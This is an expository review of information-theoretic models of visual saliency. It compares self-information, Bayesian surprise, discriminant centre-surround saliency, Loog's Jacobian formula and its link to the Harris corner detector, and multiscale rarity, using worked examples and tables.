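Past experience helps explain *search asymmetry*, a long-standing puzzle in visual search. People quickly find a bar tilted by 15 degrees among vertical bars but take much longer to find a vertical bar among tilted ones. Both displays have the same difference in angle and one target among a hundred bars, so counting orientations within the display gives the target 6.64 bits in each case.

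SUN treats a tilted bar among vertical ones differently from a vertical bar among tilted ones because vertical edges are common in natural scenes. If 40% of the edges a person has seen were vertical and 10% had the tilt of the other bars, a vertical bar has a saliency of 1.32 bits and a tilted bar 3.32 bits. The single tilted bar is then 2 bits more salient than the bars around it, and the single vertical bar is 2 bits less salient.

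People in these experiments also know what they are looking for. If a bar that looks like the target is nine times as likely under the second term as one that doesn't, the target gains 3.17 bits over the other bars. The tilted target then leads by 5.17 bits and the vertical one by only 1.17, so both searches succeed, but the vertical target is harder to find.

Letters show a similar asymmetry. A mirror-image letter is easier to find among normal letters than a normal letter among mirror images, as expected if unfamiliar shapes are improbable. This advantage disappears for Slavic readers who know both the Latin N and the Cyrillic И. All readers see the same letters, so the difference must come from experience.

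AIM can also produce these asymmetries, even though it measures rarity only within the display, because ICA learned its filters from natural photographs. The filters represent vertical edges differently from tilted ones, and in simulations tilted bars suppress a vertical bar much more than vertical bars suppress a tilted one. When the model learns its filters from handwritten digits instead, mirror-image digits stand out among normal ones, but this effect vanishes if the training set includes both kinds. Experience can therefore affect saliency through the choice of features as well as through the probabilities, and the search results alone don't show which route the brain uses.

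Some asymmetries may come from how the experiments were designed. Rosenholtz (2001) called a pair of experiments symmetric only if swapping the target and distractors preserves the relative differences between features, and asked whether several well-known experiments met this condition. In a search for a colour, for instance, the background also has a colour, so swapping the target and distractors without changing the background alters how strongly each contrasts with it. With the tilted bars, putting a tilted frame around the display can reverse the asymmetry. A fixed table of how often each angle occurs in nature doesn't predict this reversal unless people judge the angle relative to the frame. The asymmetry also appears in displays without a frame, seen through a circular window, so it doesn't depend entirely on frames.

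SUN has more trouble with ordinary pop-out. Vertical and horizontal edges are both common in natural scenes, so a lone horizontal bar among vertical ones gets about the same value as its neighbours. A green leaf in a field of poppies gets a lower value than every poppy, because green is common in past experience and red is rare, although a viewer would probably notice the leaf at once. AIM gets both cases right, because the bar and the leaf are rare in the picture. SUN can recover some of these cases with filters that respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings, since strong contrast is itself an uncommon feature, but the filters then account for the pop-out that the probabilities were supposed to explain.

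### Rare compared with what?

A model's *reference distribution* is the collection in which it counts features. AIM as tested uses the whole picture, SUN uses past experience, and a model could also use only the immediate surroundings. These choices can give completely different results for the same display.

Imagine 100 bars in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The left half contains 49 tilted bars and, well inside it, one horizontal bar. The right half contains 46 horizontal bars and a block of four vertical bars in the top corner. For the surroundings, count each bar together with the bars next to it, including diagonally, which makes nine bars in the middle of the grid. For past experience, use 40% vertical, 40% horizontal and 10% tilted. The self-information in bits is:

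| Bars | Against surroundings | Against whole display | Against past experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone horizontal bar among tilted bars | 3.17 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| Four vertical bars in the corner | 0 to 1.17 | 4.64 | 1.32 |
| 49 tilted bars | 0 to 0.58 | 1.03 | 3.32 |
| 46 other horizontal bars | 0 to 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.32 |

The lone horizontal bar is clearly the rarest when each bar is compared with its surroundings. It is not rare in the display as a whole, because there are 46 more like it on the other side, and the vertical block is rarest instead. When the bars are compared with past experience, nearly half the screen ties for rarest. Most viewers would probably notice the lone horizontal bar, and perhaps the vertical block after it, which favours comparison with the surroundings for a display like this one. That comparison would fail if the surrounding area were too small, since a bar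 compared only with itself always has zero bits.

Despite this, models based on AIM usually count features over the whole picture. *You prime what you code* (2017), which adapts AIM to explain how a target on one trial affects the search on the next, calls this an oversimplification that makes the model insensitive to local variations in how often a feature occurs. Counting locally requires a separate set of distributions for every pixel, or nearly 87,000 sets for the pictures Bruce and Tsotsos used. The paper reports that local counting improves performance only slightly, which may be because photographs rarely contain arrangements like the bars above.

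A model can also combine the surroundings with past experience. *Emergence of Visual Saliency from Natural Scenes via Context-Mediated Probability Distributions Coding* (Xu, Yang and Tsien, 2010) proposed that the visual system encodes how likely a feature is within a specific context in natural scenes. For the lone horizontal bar, the relevant probability would be how often a horizontal edge has tilted neighbours in nature. This approach requires a distribution for every kind of context, and therefore far more data.

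Hou and Zhang extended the reference distribution over time for video. Their model counts features over all the frames so far and gives older frames less weight, so a feature that was rare when it first appeared loses saliency as it keeps appearing. They tested this on one clip with 137 recorded eye movements, using the KL divergence between the saliency values where the eyes landed and those at random places. The divergence was 0.54 for their model, 0.25 for that of Itti and colleagues, and 0.34 for a model of Bayesian surprise, which measures how much each new observation changes what a viewer expects.

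## Saliency as surprise and as discrimination, 2005 to 2009

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. AIM and SUN give a place high saliency when its features are improbable, but an improbable observation can leave the observer's beliefs unchanged. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi proposed Bayesian surprise in 2002, and he and Laurent Itti used it in 2005 to predict where people look. Around the same time, Dashan Gao and Nuno Vasconcelos instead defined a place as salient if its features are easy to tell apart from those around it.

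### A change of belief

Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, illustrated the problem with television snow, the random dots on an untuned set. If a screen has 640 by 480 dots, each black or white with equal probability, every frame carries 307,200 bits of self-information, one for each dot. No other source of black-and-white pictures that size carries more on average, yet snow is dull to watch. Baldi argues that the first frame is surprising because the viewer expected a programme. After a few seconds the viewer expects random dots, so the surprise drops to almost nothing while the self-information of each frame stays at 307,200 bits.

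To calculate surprise, one has to list the hypotheses M that the observer is considering and give each a probability P(M), called the *prior*. When data D arrive, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the *posterior*:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) P(M) / P(D)

The surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

S(D) = Σ P(M | D) log₂ (P(M | D) / P(M))

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), Itti and Baldi named their unit of surprise the "wow". One wow is the surprise produced when the probability of one hypothesis doubles, and it is the same size as a bit.

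Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it. One coin always lands heads and the other is fair, so the chance of heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and heads carries 0.42 bits of self-information. After heads, the probability of the trick coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of the fair coin falls to 1/3. The surprise is 2/3 × log₂ (4/3) + 1/3 × log₂ (2/3), or 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 0.25 and carries 2 bits of self-information. Only the fair coin can land tails, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1 and the surprise is 1 bit.

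| Event | Probability | Self-information (bits) | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Tails on the first toss | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails after ten heads | 0.0005 | 11 | 10 |
| Any toss after the first tails | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a simple case of the same effect as television snow. Once the observer knows that the coin is fair, each toss is still unpredictable, but the observer learns nothing from it.

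Self-information is always the sum of the surprise and a remainder, as *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) sets out. The remainder is the self-information that the data would still have, on average, for someone who already held the posterior beliefs. For tails it is 1 bit, as in any fair toss. For heads it is 1/3 of a bit, because the coin has a one in three chance of being fair and heads from a fair coin carries 1 bit. Surprise therefore measures only what the observer learns, while rarity also includes the noise.

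Itti and Baldi used this difference to argue against detecting *outliers*, meaning data that are improbable under the observer's best hypothesis. Suppose either coin lands on its edge once in 6,000 tosses. An edge landing carries 12.6 bits of self-information, but it is equally likely with both coins, so the observer's beliefs don't change and the surprise is zero. Most people would still be astonished. Adding a hypothesis that something odd is going on, such as a sticky table, can fix this, but then the size of the surprise depends on which hypotheses the modeller included. Itti and Baldi (2009), in a journal article with the same title, accept that surprise is subjective in this way and regard it as a strength, since the same data can surprise one observer but not another.

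Surprise also depends on the direction of the divergence. Baldi's 2002 paper measured it from prior to posterior, which would make the first tails infinitely surprising, because it lowers the probability of one hypothesis from 1/2 to zero. The 2005 version reverses the direction and gives 1 bit.

Baldi considered an observer learning a coin's unknown rate of heads from many tosses, and another learning the average of a noisy quantity. In these simple cases, the surprise of the Nth observation shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the hundredth is about a tenth as surprising as the tenth. People and neurons also respond less to a repeated stimulus, which rarity within a single picture can't explain.

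### Eight people watching television

Itti and Baldi tested surprise on video. Eight people aged 23 to 32 each watched some of 50 clips. The clips lasted over 25 minutes in total and showed crowded outdoor scenes by day and night, video games, news, sport and commercials. An eye tracker recorded the right eye 240 times a second. The analysis used four viewers for each clip, which gave 200 recordings and 10,192 saccades.

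The surprise model ran 72 simulated feature detectors, sensitive to features such as colour, orientation and motion, over each small patch of the video. For each patch, it kept a set of probabilities for which simple statistical model best described the detectors' responses, and it measured how far each new frame shifted them. These probabilities were not meant to represent the viewers' beliefs. Under this measure, a continually blinking light or a shower of randomly coloured pixels is surprising only for a moment, although both keep the detectors active.

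Itti and Baldi compared surprise with five other maps. Three described only the current frame: brightness variance in a patch, edge density, and entropy. The other two were a motion map and an outlier-based saliency map. At the start of each saccade, Itti and Baldi read each map's value where the eye was about to land and at a place chosen uniformly at random, repeating the random choice 100 times. The score was the KL divergence between the two sets of values, as in Hou and Zhang's video test.

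All six maps did better than chance. From worst to best, they ranked brightness variance, edges, entropy, motion, saliency and surprise. Surprise scored nearly 20% higher than saliency and 60% higher than entropy. A seventh map, based on where the clip's other three viewers looked, scored higher than all six and served as an upper limit.

Over 72% of saccades went to places more surprising than average. The share was higher for places that several viewers chose at the same moment:

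| Viewers who agreed on the place | Saccades | Share going to places of above-average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one (all saccades) | 10,192 | 72% |
| At least two | 7,948 | 76% |
| At least three | 5,565 | 80% |
| All four | 2,951 | 84% |

Chance is probably below 50% here, which makes the 72% more impressive. Surprise maps have a few high values and many low ones, so fewer than half the places in a frame are likely to be above average. But Itti and Baldi spread the random places evenly over the screen, so a map could score higher because viewers tend to look at the middle, whether or not surprise attracts them. They also report that surprise outperformed the other maps with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. These tests apparently measured variation across the 100 random draws, so they are weak evidence that other viewers or other clips would give the same ranking.

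Later work has tested surprise using beliefs that people state. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* (2023) estimated each child's prior from pretest answers and calculated the KL divergence between posterior and prior on every trial. It reports that the children's pupils responded roughly in proportion to this change in belief after the children had made an explicit prediction. This is closer to the definition of surprise than a model of image patches is, but pupil size doesn't show where a person will look.

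Surprise is also limited as a theory of eye movements because an observer can calculate it only after the data have arrived. *Active Fovea-Based Vision Through Computationally-Effective Model-Based Prediction* (Daucé, 2018) contrasts it with models in which the observer looks wherever it expects to learn most about the scene. Such an observer needs the average surprise over everything it might see. Before the first toss of the coin, this average is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.31 bits, which equals the mutual information between the coin and the outcome of the toss. Gao and Vasconcelos also defined saliency as a mutual information, but they started from the problem of classification.

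### Telling the centre from its surround

Gao and Vasconcelos first proposed *discriminant saliency* in 2005 for recognising objects, where features were salient if they separated one class of object from all the others. Gao, Mahadevan and Vasconcelos applied the idea to bottom-up attention in *On the plausibility of the discriminant center-surround hypothesis for visual saliency* (2008). At each place they draw a small window, the centre, and a larger one around it, the surround. They then ask how well someone who sees only a feature value could guess which window it came from. The place is salient if the guess would usually be right.

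Let X be the feature value and Y the label, centre or surround. Saliency is the mutual information between them, which is a weighted sum of two KL divergences:

S = I(X;Y) = P(centre) D(p(x | centre) ‖ p(x)) + P(surround) D(p(x | surround) ‖ p(x))

The weights are the shares of measurements that come from each window, and p(x) is the distribution in the two windows together.

A horizontal bar surrounded by eight vertical bars has a saliency of 0.50 bits. The centre holds one of the nine bars and the surround holds eight, so their weights are 1/9 and 8/9. The centre is all horizontal, compared with 1/9 of the bars overall, so its divergence is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The surround is all vertical, compared with 8/9 of the bars overall, so its divergence is log₂ (9/8), or 0.17 bits. The weighted sum is 1/9 × 3.17 + 8/9 × 0.17, or 0.50 bits. A vertical bar next to the horizontal one has a saliency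 of 0.02 bits, and a vertical bar with only vertical neighbours has a saliency of zero.

The 0.50 bits is also the average surprise of an observer who doesn't know whether a bar came from the centre or the surround and is then shown its orientation. Either orientation would reveal where the bar came from, with 3.17 bits of surprise for a horizontal bar and 0.17 for a vertical one.

Klein and Frintrop, in *Center-surround Divergence of Feature Statistics for Salient Object Detection* (2011), simplified the formula by comparing the centre directly with the surround, D(p(x | centre) ‖ p(x | surround)). For the lone horizontal bar, this divergence is infinite because the surround has no horizontal bars. Discriminant saliency stays finite because the combined distribution always includes the centre.

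Gao and colleagues used 21 features: intensity, red against green, and blue against yellow at three scales each, plus filters for four orientations at three scales. The joint probability of 21 values is very hard to estimate from one window, so they calculated the mutual information of each feature separately and added the results. Features in natural images depend on one another in much the same way everywhere, so the dependence reveals little about which window a value came from. Gao and colleagues described each distribution with a generalised Gaussian, a family of curves with one parameter for width and another for how sharply the curve peaks.

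### Old experiments as tests

The maps reproduced the basic findings of visual search. A bar of a unique colour or orientation stood out, but a bar unique only in its combination of the two did not. A Q stood out among Os, but an O did not stand out among Qs. Gao and colleagues call this kind of evidence anecdotal, since many other ways of comparing a place with its surroundings would give the same results in such simple displays. They also wanted the model to make quantitative predictions.

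In 1993, H. C. Nothdurft measured how conspicuous a bar is when its angle differs from its neighbours', by having people compare it with bars that differed in brightness. Small differences in angle had no effect. Past a threshold, the bar became more conspicuous as the difference grew, and then the effect levelled off. Discriminant saliency gave a curve of the same shape, with a threshold near 10 degrees and a ceiling near 40, as in the human data, but Itti and Koch's model did not. Gao and colleagues had only two settings to choose, the sizes of the centre and the surround, and report that modest changes to them made little difference, so the match doesn't seem to come from tuning.

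They explain the curve with a simplified case in which all the distributions have the same shape and differ only in spread. If σ₀ is the spread of a filter's responses in the surround, σ₁ the spread in the centre and σ₂ the spread in both together, the saliency in natural-log units is

(P₀σ₀ + P₁σ₁)/σ₂ + ln σ₂ − P₀ ln σ₀ − P₁ ln σ₁ − 1

where P₀ and P₁ are the weights of surround and centre. In their experiments the surround had six times the radius of the centre, so P₁ is about 1/36. If the centre's responses are 1.25 times as spread out as the surround's, the formula gives 0.001 bits. At twice the spread it gives 0.012 bits and at four times 0.066. Small differences therefore count for almost nothing, which produces the threshold. The levelling off comes partly from the filters, whose responses stop falling once a bar is far from their preferred angle. Mutual information also has a limit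 of its own, because a feature can't reveal more about the label than there is to know, and with these weights that is 0.18 bits.

The formula also suggests why some searches are asymmetric. The saliency is 0.066 bits when the centre's responses are four times as spread out as the surround's, but 0.025 bits when they are a quarter as spread out. Adding a feature to a small area changes the combined distribution more than removing one does. Unlike SUN's explanation, this one doesn't depend on past experience, so it can't account for the letter asymmetry that disappears for Slavic readers.

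In 1988, Treisman and Gormican had people search for a vertical bar among bars of a different length. How easily people found it depended on the difference in length divided by the length of the other bars, a relationship known as Weber's law. A bar of length 12 among bars of length 10 should be as easy to find as one of 24 among 20s, and slightly easier than one of 10 among 12s. The target's saliency rose almost linearly with this ratio in Gao and colleagues' model, but not in Itti and Koch's. With motion filters, Gao and colleagues' model also picked out a fast item among slow ones but not a slow one among fast ones, and showed a threshold and a ceiling for differences in motion, as people do.

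Gaze data separated the models much less. On Bruce and Tsotsos's 120 photographs, the AUC was 0.7694 for discriminant saliency, 0.7547 for AIM and 0.7287 for Itti and Koch's model, while a map made from other people's fixations scored 0.8766. The 0.015 lead over AIM is smaller than the difference between AIM's scores in Bruce and Tsotsos's test and in Hou and Zhang's, so it could easily come from differences in how researchers ran the models. Gao and colleagues attribute the small gap to the AUC, which depends only on rank order, and to later fixations, which depend more on what the viewer has recognised. For the first two fixations on the pictures where viewers agreed most, discriminant saliency scored 0.85, the other two models 0.81 and the map from other people's fixations 0.95.

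The search experiments are much stronger evidence for discriminant saliency, because they test the size of the effect and bottom-up attention plays a larger part in them. But the displays are artificial, and a model could reproduce the curves even if the visual system doesn't calculate mutual information. Gao and Vasconcelos argued separately that a network with the standard stages of V1 could do this calculation, which makes it biologically plausible but doesn't show that the brain does it.

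### Three kinds of observer

Each of these definitions assumes a different observer, although some researchers later argued that they amount to one measure. Self-information assumes an observer who knows only how often each feature occurs, expressed as a probability density. Bayesian surprise assumes an observer with a set of hypotheses and a memory, because the posterior after one frame becomes the prior for the next. Discriminant saliency assumes an observer without memory who decides whether a feature belongs to the centre or the surround.

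Three simple displays show these differences. In the first, one lamp in a grid of 100 steady lamps starts to blink, and the observer had given each lamp a 1% chance of being a blinker. In the second, a grey screen turns red all at once, which the observer had also thought 1% likely. The third is a still field of random black and white dots, with a small disc in which every dot is black. The table gives the bits for each display, counting self-information over the whole display and using one part centre to eight parts surround for discriminant saliency.

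| Display | Self-information | Surprise | Discriminant saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking lamp, first blink | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0.50 |
| Blinking lamp, a minute later | 6.64 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Screen turning red | 0 everywhere | 6.64 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| Black disc, after a minute's viewing | about 1, as everywhere else | 0 | 0.10 |

The lamp distinguishes surprise from the other two measures. Most people would eventually stop paying attention to it, as surprise predicts, though surely not after a single blink. When the screen turns red, all three maps are flat, so none predicts where people will look, but only surprise detects the change.

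Discriminant saliency detects the disc because it compares the mixture of dots inside with the mixture outside. Self-information computed on single dots misses it, because black dots are as common as white ones. Self-information would also detect the disc if it were computed on patches of dots.

Klein and Frintrop tested saliency programs on displays designed to be hard in this way. AIM missed an item that differed from its neighbours but not from the display as a whole. Hou and Zhang's model missed a plain square on a textured background. Only Klein and Frintrop's own program found every odd item, but they had also designed the displays.

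Surprise works less well when the camera moves. Gao and colleagues ran their model and Itti and Baldi's on a film in which the camera followed a leopard running through grass. The surprise map was often brighter on the grass than on the leopard, while the discriminant map was bright only on the leopard. When the camera moves, each patch of the image keeps showing new grass, so the surprise model's beliefs about that patch have little chance to settle. Discriminant saliency compares each place with its surroundings, which removes most of the motion because the grass moves in much the same way everywhere. Surprise also did worse than a version of discriminant saliency built for moving backgrounds in clips of a bottle floating in the rain, a surfer, and two cyclists. Its maps were noisiest in the first frames, before the model had learned what to expect.

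## A closed formula for saliency, 2008 to 2015

The pattern-recognition researcher Marco Loog claimed in a 2008 conference abstract, *On an elementary definition of visual saliency*, that the definitions drawn from probability, information and decision theory all provide "essentially the same measure of saliency". He also claimed that a formula gives this measure using only the features around each place, and nothing the viewer has seen before. If he was right, a model doesn't have to choose whether to count features in the surroundings, the whole picture or past experience, because it doesn't count them.

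According to Raman and colleagues, Loog starts from the premise that one place is more salient than another exactly when its features have more self-information. Only the order of the places matters, so several definitions are equivalent. Antonio Torralba's 2003 model, for example, makes saliency proportional to 1/p instead of −log p. In the display of 99 vertical bars and one horizontal bar, 1/p gives the horizontal bar 100 and the others 1.01, while −log₂ p gives 6.64 and 0.014. Both maps rank the bars identically, so they would get the same AUC.

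Surprise and discriminant saliency don't fit so easily. A lamp that has blinked for a minute keeps its 6.64 bits of self-information but no longer produces surprise, and discriminant saliency detects a black disc among random dots when the self-information of single dots misses it. Loog and Lauze were a little more cautious in *The Improbability of Harris Interest Points* (2010). They described Bayesian surprise as a more elaborate scheme and Kadir and Brady's entropy as a different measure, but called Gao and colleagues' definition similar to theirs, if not exactly the same. The claim is safe only for definitions that rank places by the rarity of the same features in the same collection.

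### From places to features

The formula treats a feature as a function of position. For example, a one-dimensional image could be a strip of length 1 whose only feature is brightness. Brightness rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 80% of the strip, a slope of 0.5, and from 0.4 to 1 over the remaining 20%, a slope of 3.

A place chosen at random on the strip lies in the gentle part with probability 0.8. That part covers a brightness range of 0.4, so the density there is 0.8/0.4, or 2. In the steep part the density is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. The self-information is −log₂ 2 = −1 bit in the gentle part and −log₂ (1/3) = 1.58 bits in the steep part. The steep part is more salient because brightness changes quickly there, so few places have any given level.

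The slopes alone give the same answer. A short stretch of the strip covers a range of brightness equal to its length times the slope, so a steeper slope spreads the same probability over a wider range. The density is therefore 1 divided by the slope, which is 1/0.5 = 2 in the gentle part and 1/3 in the steep part.

A photograph has two dimensions and usually several features, so it has many slopes. The *Jacobian*, J, is the table of all of them at one place, with a row for each feature and a column for each direction. Consider a tiny square around the place x. The feature values inside it fill a tiny parallelogram in the space of possible feature values, and the area of the parallelogram is √det(JᵀJ) times that of the square. (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant.) Both shapes hold the same probability, so the density of the features φ(x) is

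p(φ(x)) = p(x) / √det(JᵀJ)

Taking minus the logarithm gives the self-information:

−log p(φ(x)) = −log p(x) + ½ log det(JᵀJ)

Mathematicians call this step a change of variables. If every place is equally likely, the term −log p(x) is the same everywhere. Halving a number and taking its logarithm don't alter the order, so Loog dropped both and defined saliency as

S(x) = det(JᵀJ)

On the strip, S is the slope squared, which is 0.25 in the gentle part and 9 in the steep part. Half the base-2 logarithm of each gives −1 and 1.58 bits, as before. In two dimensions, suppose brightness increases by 3 for each step to the right and redness increases by 2 for each step down. JᵀJ then has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so S is 36. A square one step wide becomes a 3 by 2 rectangle in feature space, and its area, 6, is the square root of S.

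Raman and colleagues describe p(x) as the term for prior knowledge that would make one location more salient than another. This is awkward because the minus sign gives a location with a higher p(x) a lower saliency, so favouring the middle of the screen would mean giving it a low probability. In SUN, a higher location term raises saliency, because the term measures how likely a target is at each location.

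### An old corner detector

Loog and Lauze used the formula to explain the *Harris detector*, a popular computer vision tool. Since 1988, programs have used it to find points in a picture that they can find again in another picture of the same scene. The detector measures the horizontal and vertical slopes of brightness and adds up their squares and products over a small weighted window. The result is a 2 by 2 table, T, and the Harris value is its determinant. Loog and Lauze leave out a small term that the original detector subtracts to suppress strong edges. The value is zero on a blank wall, where brightness doesn't change, and along a straight edge, where it changes in only one direction. It is high at a corner, where brightness changes in more than one direction.

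To apply Loog's formula, they chose features meant to favour no particular kind of structure. They described each place by the whole picture, centred on that place and multiplied by a weighting that usually fades with distance. Every grey value in this weighted patch is a feature. They proved that JᵀJ for these features is exactly T if the Harris window uses the square of the weighting. The Harris value is therefore the saliency in Loog's formula, and it is inversely proportional to the square of the patch's density. If the Harris value is 100 times as high, the density is a tenth as high and the self-information is 3.32 bits higher.

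Their example was a picture of one white horizontal stroke among dashed vertical white lines on a black background. The Harris map was bright at the stroke, and the logarithm of the probability also showed a vague response along the vertical lines.

A small calculation suggests why the stroke stands out. Suppose a vertical bar adds 4 to T for left-to-right changes in brightness and 1 for top-to-bottom changes, while a horizontal bar adds 1 and 4. If the window holds a single bar, the Harris value is 4 × 1 for either kind. If the window also takes in neighbouring vertical bars with the same total weight as that bar, the value is (4 + 4) × (1 + 1) = 16 for a vertical bar and (1 + 4) × (4 + 1) = 25 for a horizontal one. The lone horizontal bar is therefore more salient only when the window reaches its neighbours, whereas a count over the whole display would give it 6.64 bits at any spacing.

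Loog and Lauze thought their result made a compelling case for the Harris detector over other detectors. The strength of that case depends on the choice of raw grey values as features, and they acknowledged that the link to the Harris map does not hold for more complicated features. They also found no argument for any particular shape of weighting, though they suspected that a bell curve would be preferred.

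### When features recur

The strip above never has the same brightness twice. Most pictures do, and then the formula can give the wrong order.

In another strip of length 1, brightness falls from 0.5 to 0 and climbs back four times, making eight ramps that are each 0.05 long with a slope of 10, up or down. It then rises from 0.5 to 1.7 along a single ramp with a slope of 2 and a length of 0.6. The eight ramps occupy 40% of the strip and all cover the same brightness range of 0.5, so the density there is 0.8 and the self-information is 0.32 bits. The single ramp occupies 60% of the strip and covers a range of 1.2, so its density is 0.5 and its self-information is 1 bit. The single ramp is more salient by Loog's own definition, yet S is 10² = 100 on the repeated ramps and 2² = 4 on the single one.

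| Part of the strip | Density | Self-information (bits) | S = det(JᵀJ) | Bits according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ramps, slope 10 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 100 | 3.32 |
| One ramp, slope 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The formula counts only one of the eight places that have each brightness level, so it overstates the self-information by log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The correct density is the sum of p(x)/√det(JᵀJ) over all the places that share the features. Computing that sum requires searching the whole picture for matches, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

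When Raman and colleagues restate the general formula, they ask only that the features be continuously differentiable, meaning that their slopes exist and change without jumps. This condition isn't enough, because a strip with slightly rounded corners would meet it. Loog and Lauze address the problem for their own features. Their proof requires that no two places have the same weighted patch, and they show that none do if the weighting is above zero everywhere. With such a weighting, two places could have the same patch only if the picture looked identical after a shift from one place to the other. The picture would then have to repeat forever, and no picture with a finite total of squared brightness does that unless it is blank.

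This answers the mathematical objection but not the psychological one. The patches around two vertical bars at opposite ends of a display are almost the same, differing mainly in faint traces of distant things. The formula treats them as unrelated, however small the difference, so 99 vertical bars become 99 unique patches. Gilles had objected in 1998 that a very detailed description makes every patch unique, and the proof depends on that uniqueness. AIM avoids this problem by using bell curves of a certain width, which count nearly equal values together.

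The black pixel that Raman and colleagues use to illustrate preattentive saliency is another hard case for the formula. In a large white picture, it is the obvious place to look. Suppose a strip is white except for a black stretch covering 1% of its length. Counting how often each brightness occurs gives the black stretch 6.64 bits and the white 0.014. The slope of brightness is zero inside both, so the formula gives a positive value only at the two borders. Larger patches solve this, because the contents of a patch centred on the black stretch change as the patch moves away from it.

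### Too few features, or the wrong units

If a picture has fewer features than dimensions, S is zero everywhere. Suppose a photograph's only feature is brightness, with slope a from left to right and slope b from top to bottom. Then JᵀJ has a² and b² on its diagonal and ab in the other two cells, so its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0. The tiny square around a place maps to a range of brightness, which is a line with no area. In most photographs, places of equal brightness form whole contour lines, so this is another, extreme case of recurrence. Some brightness values can still be rare in the ordinary sense, and a histogram of the grey levels would find them.

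A photograph therefore needs at least two features and a video at least three, and the features must vary in different directions. If brightness and redness both change only from left to right, S is zero again. Raman and colleagues, who apply the formula to forecasting models, meet the minimum with one feature because time is their only dimension.

When there are more features than dimensions, the ranking of places by S can depend on the units of the features. Suppose each place on a strip has a brightness and a redness, so S is the sum of the two squared slopes. At one place only brightness changes, with a slope of 3, and at another only redness changes, with a slope of 2. S is 9 at the first place and 4 at the second. If redness is measured in units half as large, its slope doubles to 4, S at the second place rises to 16, and the order reverses.

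Changing the units of a feature can't change how AIM ranks locations, because AIM estimates a separate density for each feature. Loog's method spreads its density along the curve or surface that the image's features trace out. The length or area of that shape depends on all the units together, so changing one unit can change the ranking. Loog and Lauze's patches avoid this problem because their grey values all have the same unit, but brightness and redness have no natural common unit.

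Even with a single feature, a nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking of two places. On the first strip, the slope of the natural logarithm of brightness is the slope of brightness divided by the brightness. In the gentle part, at a brightness of 0.05, this gives 0.5/0.05, or 10. In the steep part, at a brightness of 0.9, it gives 3/0.9, or about 3.3, so the dark place now ranks above the bright one.

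### Do the features decide?

Loog concluded in 2008 that the low-level features used to probe a scene, rather than the scene's statistics, determine what is salient. In *Information theoretic preattentive saliency*, Loog (2011) made the milder claim that what counts as salient depends on the features used to describe the image.

The milder statement is clearly right. Every example above gives a different result when the features or their scale change, and AIM gives different results when it learns its filters from digits instead of photographs. Making this dependence explicit is probably the formula's most useful contribution. Since the formula has no density estimate, a researcher who dislikes a saliency map can't blame one and has to justify the features. Loog and Lauze suggested working this way. If a change in overall brightness shouldn't affect saliency, one should choose features that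 don't respond to it and keep the principle of rarity unchanged.

The stronger conclusion depends on the assumption that no patch recurs exactly. Loog and Lauze point out that the Harris map stays the same if the density covers a whole collection of pictures instead of one, because patches from different pictures never coincide exactly. By the same reasoning, AIM and SUN would agree when given these patches, although AIM measures how rare a feature is within the picture and SUN measures how rare it is in past experience. They disagree once they treat similar features as the same. For example, a green leaf among poppies is rare in the picture but common in experience, and a formula computed from the leaf alone cannot determine which of these matters.

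Loog could reply that experience affects saliency by changing the features. The results with mirror-image letters are compatible with that, but also with experience changing only the probabilities, which a local formula cannot account for.

Loog and Lauze's derivation uses no statistics of natural images. *Harris Corners in the Real World* takes nearly the opposite approach to the same detector. It describes the Harris criterion as an intuitive definition that early computers could handle, and examines whether the statistical regularities of natural images can improve on it.

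There is some evidence that the formula works in practice. Loog reports state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for detecting regions of interest, using features loosely inspired by histograms of oriented gradients, which describe a small area by the directions of its edges. However, detecting regions of interest is a different task from predicting fixations, and because the features had already been successful elsewhere, it is unclear how much the formula contributed to the results.

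### Rarity at every scale

In 2015, Rahman and Bruce, in *Saliency, Scale and Information*, proposed a different unifying definition. Neil Bruce had built AIM with Tsotsos, and the new model kept the explicit count. It compares a pixel with its surroundings at many sizes and keeps the size at which the pixel is rarest. They called it *maxima in information scale-space*, or MISS:

MISS(p) = max over s of −log Σ Gₛ(distance from p to q) × K(colour difference between p and q)

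The sum over the pixels q around p estimates how common p's colour is nearby. Gₛ is a bell curve of width s that gives more weight to pixels closer to p, and K is a bell curve that gives more weight to pixels similar to p in colour.

This helps with the display of 100 bars, with tilted bars on the left and mostly horizontal ones on the right. Each bar keeps the larger of two values, one calculated against its surroundings and the other against the whole display. The lone horizontal bar then gets 3.17 bits and the four vertical bars in the corner get 4.64, while all the others stay near 1, so both odd items stand out. A window covering the whole strip of eight ramps would also count all eight, and would give the single ramp the higher value.

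Rahman and Bruce showed that several existing methods contain the same sum. MISS is identical to AIM when it uses one fixed window and suitable features. The sum is also the total weight in a *bilateral filter*, which smooths a picture without blurring its edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. A pixel with few such neighbours has a small total weight and a high saliency. In graph-based visual saliency, a 2006 model, a random walker moves between places, and for one choice of dissimilarity the same products determine the probability of each move. Kadir and Brady had also looked for the best window size, but they used the peak of entropy, which needed an extra weight to correct it.

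The explicit count has a drawback that Loog's formula doesn't have. A window contains a limited number of pixels, and the more features each pixel has, the fewer pixels have similar values for all of them. Rahman and Bruce used only the red, green and blue values. For larger sets of features, they suggest treating the features as independent and estimating them one at a time, as AIM does.

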